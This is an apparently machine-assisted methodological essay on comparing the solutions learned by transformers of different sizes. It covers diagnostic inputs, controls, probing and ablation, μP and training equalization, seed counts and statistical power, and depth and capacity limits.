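Suppose two different algorithms give the right answer to every valid input. A tester who runs the same test on both will get identical records, even if the tester uses each answer to choose the next input. Any way of interpreting those records must give the same verdict on both algorithms, so the verdict is wrong about at least one of them, however many inputs the tester tried. Running time could distinguish two ordinary programs, but a transformer of a given size performs the same number of operations on any two inputs of equal length.

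The argument assumes that both algorithms are exact and that the tester sees only answers to valid inputs. Relaxing any of these assumptions gives the researcher something to work with:

- *Errors.* A trained network may carry out its algorithm imperfectly, and its mistakes may fall where that algorithm is fragile. For example, one of the two sorting solutions fails on runs of consecutive numbers, which random training lists almost never contain.
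- *Logits.* Two networks can give the same answers with different scores, as the Clock and the Pizza do.
- *Inputs beyond the training range.* A network that has seen only lists of sixteen numbers has no examples of how to treat a list of thirty-two. On longer lists the task becomes ambiguous.

A difference in error rate alone is weak evidence that the models learned different algorithms, since the small one may just be less reliable at the same algorithm. The evidence is stronger if the researcher has worked out in advance which inputs each algorithm should get wrong.

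When none of these routes works, the researcher has to look inside the network, but can still list the candidate algorithms in advance. For permutation tracking, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) listed four possible algorithms in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* and worked out the results each should give on two kinds of internal measurement.

### What a comparison across sizes requires

A small and a large model can give different outputs even if they have learned the same solution. To rule out other causes, researchers should first make sure that both models perform equally well on the training task. If the small model still gets 5% of familiar inputs wrong, its answers to diagnostic inputs will also include ordinary mistakes, which researchers may misread as evidence of a different rule or of no rule at all.

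The researcher should also fix the candidate rules before training. Every pattern of answers matches some function, so someone who looks for a rule afterwards is certain to find one. A rule found afterwards can still be sound. The first-symbol rule, for example, is simple, and eighteen separately trained models gave nearly identical judgments that fit it. But a rule found in one set of answers should then predict the answers to new inputs.

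Diagnostic inputs should differ from training inputs only in that the rules disagree on them. If they are also longer or use rarer words, a model may fail because of the length or vocabulary. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, built a check for this into their experiments on the language model RoBERTa. In one task, the model sorted sentences into two classes that it could tell apart by grammar (whether the main verb ended in "-ing") or by a surface cue (whether the sentence contained "the"). The two cues always agreed in the training sentences.

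The test sentences had conflicting cues, but they also used new sentence patterns. Warstadt and colleagues therefore added auxiliary sentences with the same new patterns, in which the cues agreed again. Both rules give an auxiliary sentence the same label, so if a model gets it wrong, the error must come from the new pattern. In a comparison across sizes, both sizes should pass such a check before anyone interprets their answers to the diagnostic inputs.

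Finally, each size must be able to represent each rule, or an inability will look like a preference. Warstadt and colleagues tested this with control tasks, in which only one cue could explain the training labels. They dropped a task about antonyms, such as "little" and "big" in the same sentence, after finding that only the version of RoBERTa with the most pretraining could solve the control. For the cues they kept, versions with little pretraining often passed the grammatical controls but still followed the surface cue when both were available, so their choice of the surface cue reflected a preference.

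The bracket task needs the same kind of control. No one-layer model learned nesting, either because one layer cannot learn to check nesting under that training or because such models tend to learn counting instead. Training one-layer models on strings that only the nesting rule labels correctly would help distinguish these explanations.

High training accuracy is no substitute for a control. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. One-layer models reached perfect accuracy at the training lengths but failed on the longer numbers at every width tested. Passing a control shows that a model of that size can learn the rule, but failing it shows only that this training procedure did not find the rule.

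Warstadt and colleagues also measured how strong a model's preference was. They replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences with ones in which the surface and grammatical cues conflicted and the label followed the grammar. Two models that both rely on the surface cue may need different amounts of this evidence before they switch to the grammatical one. This method could therefore reveal an effect of size that is too weak to change which cue a model prefers.

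### Whether unfamiliar inputs reveal the usual method

The main objection to this design is that a model may treat unfamiliar inputs differently from familiar ones. Diagnostic inputs are always unfamiliar, because training never included a case where the rules give different answers. The model may therefore answer them with a fallback instead of the method that produced its training accuracy.

The eighteen first-symbol models show that this can happen. They cannot have used the first symbol alone on familiar strings, because it gives the wrong label for half of the false ones. Li and colleagues suggest that the first-symbol rule is left over from early in training, and that the models learned to suppress it on familiar strings but not on unfamiliar ones. As evidence, they note that the rule survived only in models trained without weight decay, which tends to remove unused parts of a network.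 Many of the one-layer models that ended up counting also seem to have gone through a first-symbol phase.

In that case the training data exposed the mismatch. Training examples usually can't do this, because each candidate rule fits all of them by design. A model could count brackets in familiar strings and do something closer to checking nesting in unfamiliar ones, and its training accuracy would not show the difference.

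How much the objection matters depends on the claim. Outputs on diagnostic inputs are direct evidence about whether small and large models learn different functions, because those outputs are part of each function. A claim about the procedure the models use on familiar inputs also needs evidence from inside the network.

One source is probing, in which a researcher trains a small classifier to read some piece of information from a model's internal activity. In the bracket task, this could be whether more brackets have closed than opened at any point so far, which the nesting rule needs but the counting rule doesn't. A probe works on familiar inputs, but it shows only that the information is present, not whether the model uses it.

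Ablation tests what information a model uses, but it does not fully avoid the objection. In the three-bit task, setting the last two bits to zero should not affect a model that reads only the first bit. But doing this to the training string 101 produces 100, which is a diagnostic input. Ablating a part deeper in the network can likewise create internal activity that never occurred in training.

In the bracket experiments, Li and colleagues made every attention head spread its attention evenly over all earlier symbols. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average, while answers to the diagnostic strings changed substantially. Across models, the two effects had a correlation of just 0.24, so an ablation on familiar strings was a poor guide to which parts mattered on diagnostic ones. Li and colleagues suspect that backup mechanisms in the networks make up for the loss on familiar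 strings. Researchers should run ablations on both kinds of input.

Their main result is more reassuring, and concerns whether a model's internals on familiar strings could predict which rule it would follow on unfamiliar ones. They looked for attention heads that track violations, meaning heads whose attention separates positions where more brackets have closed than opened from all other positions. A head qualified if it did this in at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both kinds of position.

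Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head followed the nesting rule on most diagnostic strings. Of all the models that followed the rule, 68% had such a head. It is not surprising that the rest managed without one, because *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) shows that many different attention patterns can achieve nearly the best possible loss on bracket languages. A model with such a head therefore probably follows the nesting rule, but the lack of one is little evidence that it doesn't. A comparable attention pattern also predicted the rule in models trained on question formation.

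Li and colleagues then ranked models by how likely they were to follow nesting, and scored the rankings on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On models they had set aside, rankings based on the heads scored 0.85, while rankings based only on depth, number of heads and weight decay scored 0.95. When they instead set aside every model with a particular combination of depth and weight decay, rankings based on the heads scored 0.73 and those based on the settings scored 0.54. This harder test is closer to the situation of a researcher who has trained a model of a new size and has no earlier models of that size to compare it with.

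Behaviour on familiar and unfamiliar strings is therefore probably related, but these results do not identify the mechanism. Some of the heads attended more to violations, while others switched between violations and the remaining positions depending on whether the string ended on a violation. When Li and colleagues classified heads by their behaviour on diagnostic strings, ablation made models with the first pattern nest less and models with the switching pattern nest more. When they classified heads by familiar strings instead, ablation tended to reduce nesting for both patterns, so a head can evidently be a good sign of a rule without helping to carry it out.

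Evidence from other settings is less encouraging. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* reports that the simplified models researchers use to explain a network generally match it less well on unfamiliar inputs. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether tools that read a large language model's internal activity help predict the effect of editing a prompt. AI agents with the tools did no better than agents that had only read the transcript. That task is harder than choosing between two known rules, and it doesn't include a population of similar models in which to look for a pattern.

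## Keeping training equal across sizes and comparing many runs

Even with good diagnostic inputs, a comparison between small and large models is unreliable if their training was unequal. For two models of the same size, "trained the same way" means the same examples, in the same order, with the same settings. For models of different sizes, it has several conflicting meanings. Doubling a transformer's width doubles most of its weight matrices in both directions, so the number of parameters and the computation per training step roughly quadruple. The wide model therefore uses about four times the computation if both models take the same number of steps, or sees about a quarter as many examples if both use the same computation.

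Each way of making training equal supports a different claim:

| What the researcher holds equal | What still differs | Claim that a difference in solution supports |
|---|---|---|
| Data, steps and all settings | How strongly each step changes the model | Size changes the solution under this particular recipe |
| Data and steps, with settings tuned for each size | The settings, and how close each model is to finishing | Well-tuned models of these sizes differ after this much training |
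| Computation | The number of examples | On a fixed budget, the choice of size affects the solution |
| Final loss | The number of steps and examples | The models differ even when they do equally well in training |
| Data and steps, with settings rescaled by width | The width itself, and how quickly each model learns | Width matters beyond its effect on the strength of each step |

The right way to equalize training depends on the purpose of the comparison. A developer with a fixed budget needs to compare models trained with equal computation. An interpretability researcher who hopes to study a small model in place of a large one cares more about comparing finished models trained with sensible settings.

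Matching small and large models by loss has limited use. A large model often reaches a given loss sooner, so this can mean comparing an early snapshot of it with a late snapshot of the small model. On a task like sorting, every successful run ends with a loss near zero, and a match near zero doesn't show that either model has settled on its final solution.

### One learning rate acts differently at different widths

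A unit in a wide layer adds up more terms than a unit in a narrow one. If a training step pushes all those terms in the same direction, the total moves further in the wide layer. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, illustrate this with a network that has one input, $n$ hidden units and one output:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i u_i x.$$

In the standard parametrization, the usual default, the weights $u_i$ start as random numbers with variance 1 and the weights $v_i$ with variance $1/n$. Positive and negative terms largely cancel, so the output starts at about the same size whatever the width. One step of training with a learning rate of 1 then adds $\theta u_i$ to each $v_i$ and $\theta v_i$ to each $u_i$, where $\theta$ is a number that depends on the example and the error. The output becomes

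$$f(x) = \left(\sum v_i u_i + \theta \sum u_i^2 + \theta \sum v_i^2 + \theta^2 \sum u_i v_i\right)x.$$

Squares are never negative, so they can't cancel when summed. The sum of the $v_i^2$ is about 1, but the sum of the $u_i^2$ is about $n$. With $\theta = 0.01$ and $x = 1$, the step moves the output by about 2.6 at a width of 256 and about 82 at a width of 8,192.

The same problem occurs in full-sized networks. Yang and colleagues trained MLPs with two hidden layers to classify images, and the best learning rate differed by roughly a factor of ten between the narrowest and widest networks. The narrowest network's best rate gave very poor results in the widest network or made training fail outright.

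Lowering the learning rate for the whole network fixes only part of this. In the example, dividing the rate by $n$ keeps the change in the output at about $\theta$ for every width, but almost all of that change now comes from the $v_i$. The $u_i$ contribute only $\theta/n$, so a very wide network hardly trains its input layer. Similarly, in a wide transformer, a rate low enough to keep the logits from growing too large barely changes the word embeddings. *Unlocking Feature Learning in Gated Delta Networks at Scale* (2026) describes the extreme case, called lazy training, in which a network's internal features barely change from their random starting state.

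Lazy training matters when comparing solutions because many solutions consist of learned features. For example, networks that add numbers modulo 59 have to learn to place those numbers on circles. If a narrow network learns such features but a wide one can't because its learning rate is too low, the two will end up with different solutions for reasons unrelated to how much the wide network could represent.

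The effect of the starting scale also depends on width. If every weight starts with the same standard deviation $\sigma$, a sum of $n$ independent terms has a typical size of $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, assuming inputs of size 1. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-Task Recurrence*, used a default of 0.02 for models of different widths. That gives sums of about 0.64 at a width of 1,024 and 1.28 at 4,096, though the rescaling steps inside a transformer offset some of the difference. Starting scale can also directly determine which solution a network learns. Gatmiry and colleagues could steer nearly all of their sorting networks to either solution by giving one layer slightly larger starting weights than the other.

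### Maximal update parametrization

A parametrization, in the definition that *u-μP* (2024) repeats from Yang and colleagues, is a rule for changing a network's settings when its width changes. The maximal update parametrization, or μP, aims to make each training step change the activity of every layer by about the same amount at any width. If a researcher multiplies the width by $m$, the rules are:

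| Setting | Input weights and all biases | Hidden weights | Output weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting variance | Unchanged | Divide by $m$ | Divide by $m^2$ |
| Learning rate, plain gradient descent | Multiply by $m$ | Unchanged | Divide by $m$ |
| Learning rate, Adam | Unchanged | Divide by $m$ | Divide by $m$ |

Adam, a common training method for transformers, adjusts each parameter's step according to the recent size of its gradients. The standard parametrization keeps all the learning rates unchanged and divides the starting variance of the output weights by $m$ instead of $m^2$.

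For transformers, μP also requires each attention head to divide its scores by $d$ instead of the usual $\sqrt{d}$, where each score is the dot product of two vectors of $d$ numbers. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ is correct while the vectors are random, but training aligns them, and their dot product then grows in proportion to $d$.

In the small example, μP starts the $v_i$ with variance $1/n^2$ and uses a learning rate of $1/n$ for them and $n$ for the $u_i$. After one step, the output is

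$$f(x) = \left(\sum v_i u_i + \frac{\theta}{n}\sum u_i^2 + \theta n \sum v_i^2 + \theta^2 \sum u_i v_i\right)x.$$

The two middle terms are now about $\theta$ each, so both layers contribute equally. With $\theta = 0.01$, the output moves by about 0.02 at both widths.

Under μP, the best learning rate for an image classifier of width 128 was also the best at width 8,192. Yang and colleagues then chose settings on a language model with 40 million parameters and used them to train one with 6.7 billion. The search took about 7% as much compute as training the large model. *σTransfer* (2026) attributes this to μP networks approaching a common limit as they get wider, so a learning rate that works well at one width keeps working at larger ones.

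The method doesn't carry over settings used mainly to prevent overfitting, such as weight decay. In the bracket experiments, weight decay affected which rule a model kept. The method's theory also covers only width. Yang and colleagues found that most settings transferred across depth too in one common type of transformer, but the best starting scale did not transfer well, so researchers comparing models of different depths still have to tune each one.

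*Transferable Graph Metanetworks* (2026) points out that a parametrization governs only how models of different widths relate, and that a researcher can choose the constants so that μP and the standard version agree exactly at one width. μP therefore doesn't pick out one correct version of a model. The two rules can scale the same narrow network up to two different wide ones. If the wide network learns a new solution only under the standard rule, the likely cause is the strength of the training steps. If it does so under both rules, the case for an effect of width is much stronger.

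μP might remove the difference under study by making all widths behave alike. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, tested how similar μP networks of different widths are. Wide enough networks had similar losses, logits on individual test items and attention patterns. On an easy image task, networks 128 units wide behaved like much wider ones for a full pass through five million images. On a text dataset, this required a width of about 4,000. Narrower networks matched the wide ones at first but then fell behind, and this happened earlier on harder tasks.

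μP does not force narrow and wide networks to learn the same function. Yang and colleagues note that if it did, their method of tuning settings on a small model would be useless, because nobody would need to train the large one. For the method to work, the best settings must stop changing at a width where the learned function is still changing. They say that theory doesn't yet explain why this happens.

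The agreement among wide networks is limited evidence that they learn the same solution. Vyas and colleagues measured it on ordinary held-out images and text, so networks that agreed there might still disagree on diagnostic inputs. They also found that when training repeated the same data many times, as it does in many small algorithmic tasks, performance on the training set still depended on width, even among the widest networks.

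### When to stop training

Training a shallow model and a deeper one for the same number of steps can make them appear to learn different solutions, because the shallow model may still be approaching the solution that the deeper one has already reached.

Chen and colleagues studied sequences in which a fixed rule computes each number from the previous two, modulo 127. One rule adds the last two numbers, and another adds twice the last number to three times the one before it. In one version of the task, each sequence follows a single rule that the model must infer from the numbers. In another, a tag before each number identifies the rule. Some versions also hide numbers, so the model has to use numbers from further back.

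One-layer transformers needed substantially more passes through the training data than two-layer ones before they could predict new sequences. This held with three unnamed rules, with one rule and up to four consecutive numbers hidden, and with two tagged rules and single numbers hidden. A researcher who stopped training as soon as the two-layer models succeeded would have concluded that one layer was not enough.

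To test whether trained models used the recent numbers, Chen and colleagues gave them sequences of six random numbers followed by two generated by one of two rules. A model that applies the rule to recent numbers should predict the next one correctly, while a model that relies on the whole sequence should fail. The four two-layer models were right at least 98% of the time, and a one-layer model at least 99.5%. This suggests that depth affected learning speed more than what the models learned.

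However, their internals differed. A simple probe on the second layer of a two-layer model could tell which of the two rules was in force with about 98% accuracy, while the same kind of probe did no better than chance on one-layer models. The one-layer models must use the rule somehow, since they continue both kinds of sequence correctly, but at the places tested they don't encode which rule applies in a form this probe can read. They may use a different procedure or only encode the same one differently.

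Some models also pass through one solution on the way to another. Consider the rule that adds the last three numbers. Every sequence it generates also satisfies a shorter formula:

$$q_t = q_{t-1} + q_{t-2} + q_{t-3} \quad\Rightarrow\quad q_t = 2q_{t-1} - q_{t-4}.$$

In the sequence 1, 1, 1, 3, 5, 9, 17, the last number is both $9 + 5 + 3$ and $2 \times 9 - 1$. The second formula is a shortcut that uses two earlier numbers instead of three, but it reaches four places back, so it can't predict the fourth number. Other three-term rules have shortcuts that become available later in the sequence. When the shortcut missed only the first few predictions, two-layer models learned it readily and struggled to learn the original rule. When it missed nine or more, they tended to learn the original rule directly. In between, they learned the shortcut first and the original rule later. Chen and colleagues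 did not compare sizes in this experiment, but if a small model went through the same two stages more slowly than a large one, stopping both at the same step could leave them using different rules.

A model that runs out of training time may still be able to learn the task. Models trained on four unnamed rules at once stayed near chance on new sequences, even with twelve layers or a width of 4,096. When Chen and colleagues introduced the rules one at a time, a two-layer model learned five and a four-layer model learned ten. The failures therefore reflected the training procedure at least as much as model size.

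Researchers can check whether a solution is still changing, though they can't prove that it is final. Gatmiry and colleagues classified their sorting networks after 60,000 training steps and again after 100,000. None of the 775 networks switched from one solution to the other. During the extra training, sixteen stopped solving the task, fourteen of them at the smallest width.

### Why one run per size is not enough

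The seed can influence the solution as much as the size does. Zhao and colleagues showed how much this matters by training hundreds of transformers at each size on two tasks:

| | Counting | Addition |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Given 5 and 9, write 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | Add two numbers, writing the last digit first |
| Longest training example | 30 | 35 digits |
| Test length | 60 | 40 digits |
| Seeds per size | 250 | 200 |
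| Widths tested | 64 to 1,024, with 4 layers | 64 to 768, with 6 layers |
| Depths tested | 1 to 8 layers, at width 512 | 1 to 12 layers, at width 512 |

In the addition task, the models also received markers that helped them match digits in the same place. Both tasks tested whether a model that had mastered the training lengths would succeed on longer examples.

Performance on the longer examples was bimodal at many sizes, with most runs doing either well or badly. The trend across sizes could therefore look very different depending on the seed. In the counting task, seed 93 produced a sudden jump in accuracy as the models grew, while seed 205 produced a nearly straight line. Giving a small and a large model the same seed does not make them a matched pair, because the starting weights it generates for one have no meaningful relation to those it generates for the other. Giving them the same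 order of data, however, does remove one source of variation.

In the addition task, the most common accuracy jumped sharply at a certain size, but across the full set of runs, the fraction above 20% accuracy changed gradually, as did the average accuracy of those runs. The most common outcome can flip when the fraction of successful runs moves from just under half to just over half. A researcher with one run per size will usually get a result close to the most common outcome, and so will tend to see the jump but not the gradual change.

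A strict scoring rule could create two clusters artificially. Zhao and colleagues first scored an answer as right only if every digit was right, so they repeated the analysis with a continuous measure. For each test sequence they took the highest loss on any single token, then averaged over the test set $X$:

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \max_i \left[-\log p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})\right].$$

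Suppose a model is almost certain of 39 digits in a 40-digit answer, but gives the correct remaining digit a probability of 0.4 and another digit a higher one. If the correct digit's probability rises to 0.6, the answer changes from wrong to right, but the highest loss on any digit falls only from 0.92 to 0.51. The highest loss is also more sensitive to a single mistake than the average loss, which is just 0.02 for the wrong answer because the other 39 digits have almost no loss. The runs still formed clusters when measured by highest loss, clearly for addition but less sharply for counting, where the failed runs were more spread out.

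In the addition experiments, the first appearance of successful runs really was abrupt. None of the smallest models generalized to longer numbers, but some runs did once models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer when Zhao and colleagues varied the width. They interpret these thresholds as the minimum capacity for the task. Both are below the size at which the most common outcome jumps, so a study with one run per size would probably have overestimated how large a model needs to be.

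In the counting task, the average accuracy of the four-layer models fell and then recovered as they became wider. The dip came from a drop in the number of runs with at least 50% accuracy, since the average among those runs rose steadily with width. Every counting model used the same learning rate, although the widths differed by a factor of sixteen. If that rate suited wider networks less well, it could explain the fall, but it would not so easily explain the recovery.

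The two clusters are also not necessarily two algorithms. Zhao and colleagues did not work out what procedure the successful or failed runs used, and the failed runs could have used several. They measured the share of runs that generalize to longer inputs, which can be treated as the share that learned a particular procedure only if other evidence links that behaviour to the procedure. In the sorting task, removing the second attention layer provides such evidence.

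### How many runs a comparison needs

Gatmiry and colleagues trained 100 sorting networks of one size with both layers starting at the same scale, and 26% learned the solution that uses both layers. Call it solution A, and suppose a second size has exactly the same share. A researcher who trains one network of each size will still see different solutions with probability

$$2 \times 0.26 \times 0.74 = 0.38.$$

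Even if size had no effect, the two networks would differ 38% of the time. If the share at the second size were really 50%, they would differ 50% of the time, so a difference is only weak evidence that size matters. Agreement is also weak evidence that it doesn't, because even with shares of 10% and 90%, two single runs would match 18% of the time.

To find out how many runs would be enough, the researcher chooses a significance level, which is the accepted risk of declaring a difference when there is none, and the power, which is the chance of detecting a difference that does exist. For a 5% level and 80% power, the usual approximation for the number of runs at each size is

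$$n \approx \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})} + 0.84\sqrt{s_1(1-s_1) + s_2(1-s_2)}\right)^2}{(s_1 - s_2)^2},$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the true shares and $\bar{s}$ is their average. Because the gap between the shares appears squared in the denominator, small effects are expensive:

| True shares | Runs needed at each size |
|---|---|
| 26% and 75% | About 15 |
| 26% and 50% | About 63 |
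| 43% and 57% | About 200 |
| 26% and 36% | About 335 |

Even the 200 runs per size in the addition experiment would therefore miss many differences smaller than 14 percentage points when the shares are near a half. With five runs per size, an exact test would detect a moderate difference, such as true shares of 26% and 50%, only about one time in twenty. A complete reversal is much easier to establish. If four runs at one size all learn solution A and four at the other all learn something else, the same test gives a probability below 3% that a split this extreme would occur by chance.

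A share also needs an interval around it, showing which true values are compatible with the runs. The simplest formula fails when a solution never appears, because it then gives an interval of zero width, as if the researcher knew the solution to be impossible. The Wilson interval avoids this. If a fraction $\hat{s}$ of $n$ runs end in the solution, it extends over

$$\frac{\hat{s} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{s}(1-\hat{s})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

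where $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval and 2.58 for a 99% interval. For 26 cases in 100 runs, the 99% interval goes from 16% to 39%. For zero cases, the upper end simplifies to $z^2/(n + z^2)$, and with 70 runs this is 8.7%. That is how to read the result that none of the sorting networks of width 80 used both layers. The sample contained 70 networks, so a true share of up to about 9% remains possible.

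These intervals account for sampling error but not for the choice of which runs to count. Gatmiry and colleagues reasonably left out networks that never learned to sort, because removing a layer from such a network can't show how it sorts. But suppose 30 of 100 small models fail and the other 70 all learn solution A. Solution A's share is then 100% of the models that learned the task but 70% of all runs. If large models rarely fail, counting only the successful runs compares a selected group of small models with nearly all the large ones, so readers need both percentages.

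Comparing many sizes can also produce false positives. Eight sizes make 28 pairs, and at a 5% significance level, one or two of those pairs would probably show a difference even if size had no effect. A single test for a trend across all the sizes avoids most of this problem, provided the researcher doesn't assume that the share can only rise or only fall.

### A short protocol

1. Sweep width at a fixed depth and depth at a fixed width, and include enough sizes to catch a reversal like the one in the counting task.
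2. Tune the learning rate and starting scale for each size, or use μP for width and show that moderate changes in the settings leave the result alone. Judge the settings by performance on ordinary inputs, because choosing them by the answers to diagnostic inputs would amount to choosing the solution.
3. Train past the point where the slowest size has learned the task, and classify each model at several points to see whether its solution is still changing.
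4. Decide in advance how small a difference in shares would matter, and run enough seeds at each size to detect it.
5. Report the solution share at each size with its interval, along with the number of runs that failed to learn the task or matched no candidate rule.

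## Why size could change which solution is learned

If small and large models still learn different solutions after a researcher has equalized training and run enough seeds, the small model may be unable to represent the large one's solution, or it may use its parameters for something else. Size may also change which solution is easier to reach when both are possible, or how much runs of the same size differ. Each explanation predicts a different result from changing the data, the training time or the starting weights.

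### Too few layers for the computation

The clearest case of inability comes from tasks with many steps in a fixed order. Imagine a walker on a line of four squares who receives instructions to move left or right, and who stays put if there is a wall in the way. The network has to give the walker's position after every instruction. The walker is an example of an automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states whose next state depends only on its current state and the next input:

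$$q_t = \delta(q_{t-1}, \sigma_t).$$

Here $q_t$ is the state after $t$ inputs, $\sigma_t$ is the input at step $t$, and $\delta$ is the rule for moving between states.

A network could carry out one instruction per layer. An ordinary transformer passes through each layer only once, so a list of 100 instructions would need about 100 layers. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, proved that far fewer are enough. The network can combine instructions before it knows where the walker is, because any series of instructions amounts to a table that gives the final square for each starting square:

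| Instructions | From 1 | From 2 | From 3 | From 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Left | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Right, right | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Left, left | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Right, right, left, left | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The last row follows from the two rows above it, without going back to the single moves. Each round of combining doubles the number of instructions covered, so 100 instructions take seven rounds ($2^7 = 128$), and the depth needed grows only with the logarithm of the length. One of the four algorithms that Li, Guo and Andreas listed for tracking permutations also combines its inputs this way.

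Liu and colleagues call a solution a shortcut if its depth grows more slowly than the length of the input. Some tasks have shortcuts of constant depth. For example, a single attention layer can count the ones in a string by averaging the bits, and the MLP can then work out whether the count is odd. A slightly modified transformer can track the walker with only two layers, however long the line or the list of instructions. It finds the last time the walker stood at a wall and adds the net movement since then. Tracking arbitrary rearrangements of five objects probably has no constant-depth solution, although the proof depends on an unproven conjecture about circuits.

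These results describe what happens as inputs get longer while width stays within reasonable bounds. At a fixed length, width can make up for missing depth. Ten layers could process 100 left-or-right instructions if each layer handled ten at once. A layer that stored every possible case would need a width of around $2^{10}$, or 1,024, which is large but feasible. With 10,000 instructions and 100 layers, each layer would have to handle 100 at once, and the width needed would be around $2^{100}$, which is not feasible. So at the lengths used in most small experiments, a shallow network is seldom strictly incapable of a task.

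Width can also limit which solutions a model can implement. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) proved this in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* for a family of lookup tasks whose difficulty depends on a number $m$. If attention always averages every position equally, the width needed grows roughly as $2^m$ at a given depth and numerical precision. A single ordinary attention head needs a width only proportional to $m$.

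### How well depth limits predict training

Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers to track 19 automata over sequences of 100 inputs. For every automaton, including those with no known constant-depth solution, at least one network got more than 99% of new sequences right. More complex automata, in which the order of the inputs matters, needed deeper networks, as the theory suggests. No network had close to 100 layers, so the successful ones must all have used shortcuts of some kind. In networks trained on the walker task, some attention heads averaged over all earlier positions and others located the latest visit to each wall, much as in the two-layer construction.

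The shortcuts were less reliable on unfamiliar inputs. Networks that tracked whether the number of ones was odd became less accurate on longer strings and when the proportion of ones differed from the one half used in training. A network that counts the ones and then checks whether the count is odd would fail this way, because its MLP was not trained on some of the counts. Recurrent networks stayed perfectly accurate on the same tests, as did transformers that Liu and colleagues trained to write out each intermediate state while attending mainly to recent positions. Depth can therefore affect a model's answers to diagnostic inputs as well as its score on familiar ones.

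Altabaa and colleagues ran a broader test of how well theory predicts training. They used seven theories of transformers to classify 19 tasks as easy or hard, although one theory applied to only some of the tasks. They then trained networks with four layers and a width of 256, using five seeds and several amounts of data. They counted a task as easy in practice if any run scored at least 90% of the way from chance to perfect on the largest inputs. Their results add up to 34 correct out of 40 "hard" predictions and 47 correct out of 83 "easy" ones.

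A prediction that a task is "easy" often relies on a set of weights that someone has worked out by hand, and training may never find those weights. Some theories give only an upper limit on what transformers can do, so under those theories "easy" means only that the limit doesn't rule the task out.

A prediction that a task is hard can also be right for the wrong reason. Several theories correctly predicted that the networks would fail at telling whether a string has an odd or even number of ones. But even on eight-bit strings, of which there are only 256, training accuracy stayed between 49.7% and 59.1% with 65,536 examples. A network of that size should have the capacity for such a small task. Liu and colleagues' networks learned it on 100-bit strings when training supplied the correct state at every position. Altabaa and colleagues also found that a task about whether two points in a graph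 are connected by an edge became learnable when they gave the network feedback on every edge, not only on the final answer.

These runs all used one architecture, so they don't compare small models with large ones. They do show that a model's failure to learn a solution in training is weak evidence that it can't represent it. If models of a given size can't represent a solution, no training run at that size should find it, whatever the data, learning rate or number of seeds. A single model of that size that has the solution is enough to refute this explanation, however its weights were obtained.

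### Capacity spent on other tasks

A small model may be able to represent a solution but fail to learn it because it uses its capacity for the rest of its training data. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, begin their case for this with the usual formula for how loss falls with scale:

$$L(N,D) = L_0 + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

$N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the amount of data and $L_0$ is the loss that no model can avoid. $A$ and $B$ are constants, and the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are about 0.46 and 0.51. Unlimited data would remove the last term but leave $A/N^{\alpha}$. If the small model's loss would still be higher than the loss a large model reaches on limited data, no amount of extra data will close the gap.

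The formula also implies that a model less than roughly a quarter of the large model's size can never catch up, however much data it trains on. This assumes that training compute is proportional to $N \times D$ and that the large model splits its compute optimally between size and data. The last term of the large model's loss is then $\alpha/\beta$, or about 0.9, times the middle term, so its avoidable loss is about $1.9A/N^{\alpha}$. A model a quarter of the size has a middle term about that large on its own, since $4^{0.46}$ is also about 1.9.

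This argument assumes the formula holds for unlimited data, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it may not. It also concerns only the total loss, so the small model could either fail certain tasks completely or do every task slightly worse.

To find out which, Huang and colleagues built a mixture of simple regression tasks (predicting numbers from other numbers). Each task $k$ appears with frequency $\pi_k$ and depends on several features of the input, of strengths $\lambda_{k,1}, \lambda_{k,2}$ and so on. The tasks share no features. A network of width $N$ has room for $N$ features in all, and they proved that the best choice is to keep those with the highest utility:

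$$u_{k,j} = \pi_k \lambda_{k,j}.$$

Suppose one task makes up 95% of the data and another 5%, and both have features of strength 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and 1/25:

| Feature | Utility in the common task | Utility in the rare task |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.950 | 0.050 |
| 2nd | 0.238 | 0.013 |
| 3rd | 0.106 | 0.006 |
| 4th | 0.059 | 0.003 |
| 5th | 0.038 | 0.002 |

A network of width 4 uses all its capacity for the common task. A network of width 5 also learns the first feature of the rare task, because 0.050 is more than 0.038. Yet even a network of width 1 could learn that feature if it were trained only on the rare task.

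Networks trained on mixtures of 32 tasks closely followed this ranking. When the tasks also differed in complexity, the order depended on more than frequency, because a strong feature of a rare task can rank above the weaker features of a common one. Training for a million steps instead of 100,000 did not help the narrow networks learn the tasks they had missed, which is evidence against the idea that they were only learning more slowly.

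### How common tasks erase rare ones

The ranking describes where training should end up. Huang and colleagues also explain how, during training, narrow networks lose what they have learned about rare tasks. Each training step follows a gradient, the direction in which small changes to the parameters reduce the loss fastest. Gradient interference occurs when the step for one task undoes progress on another.

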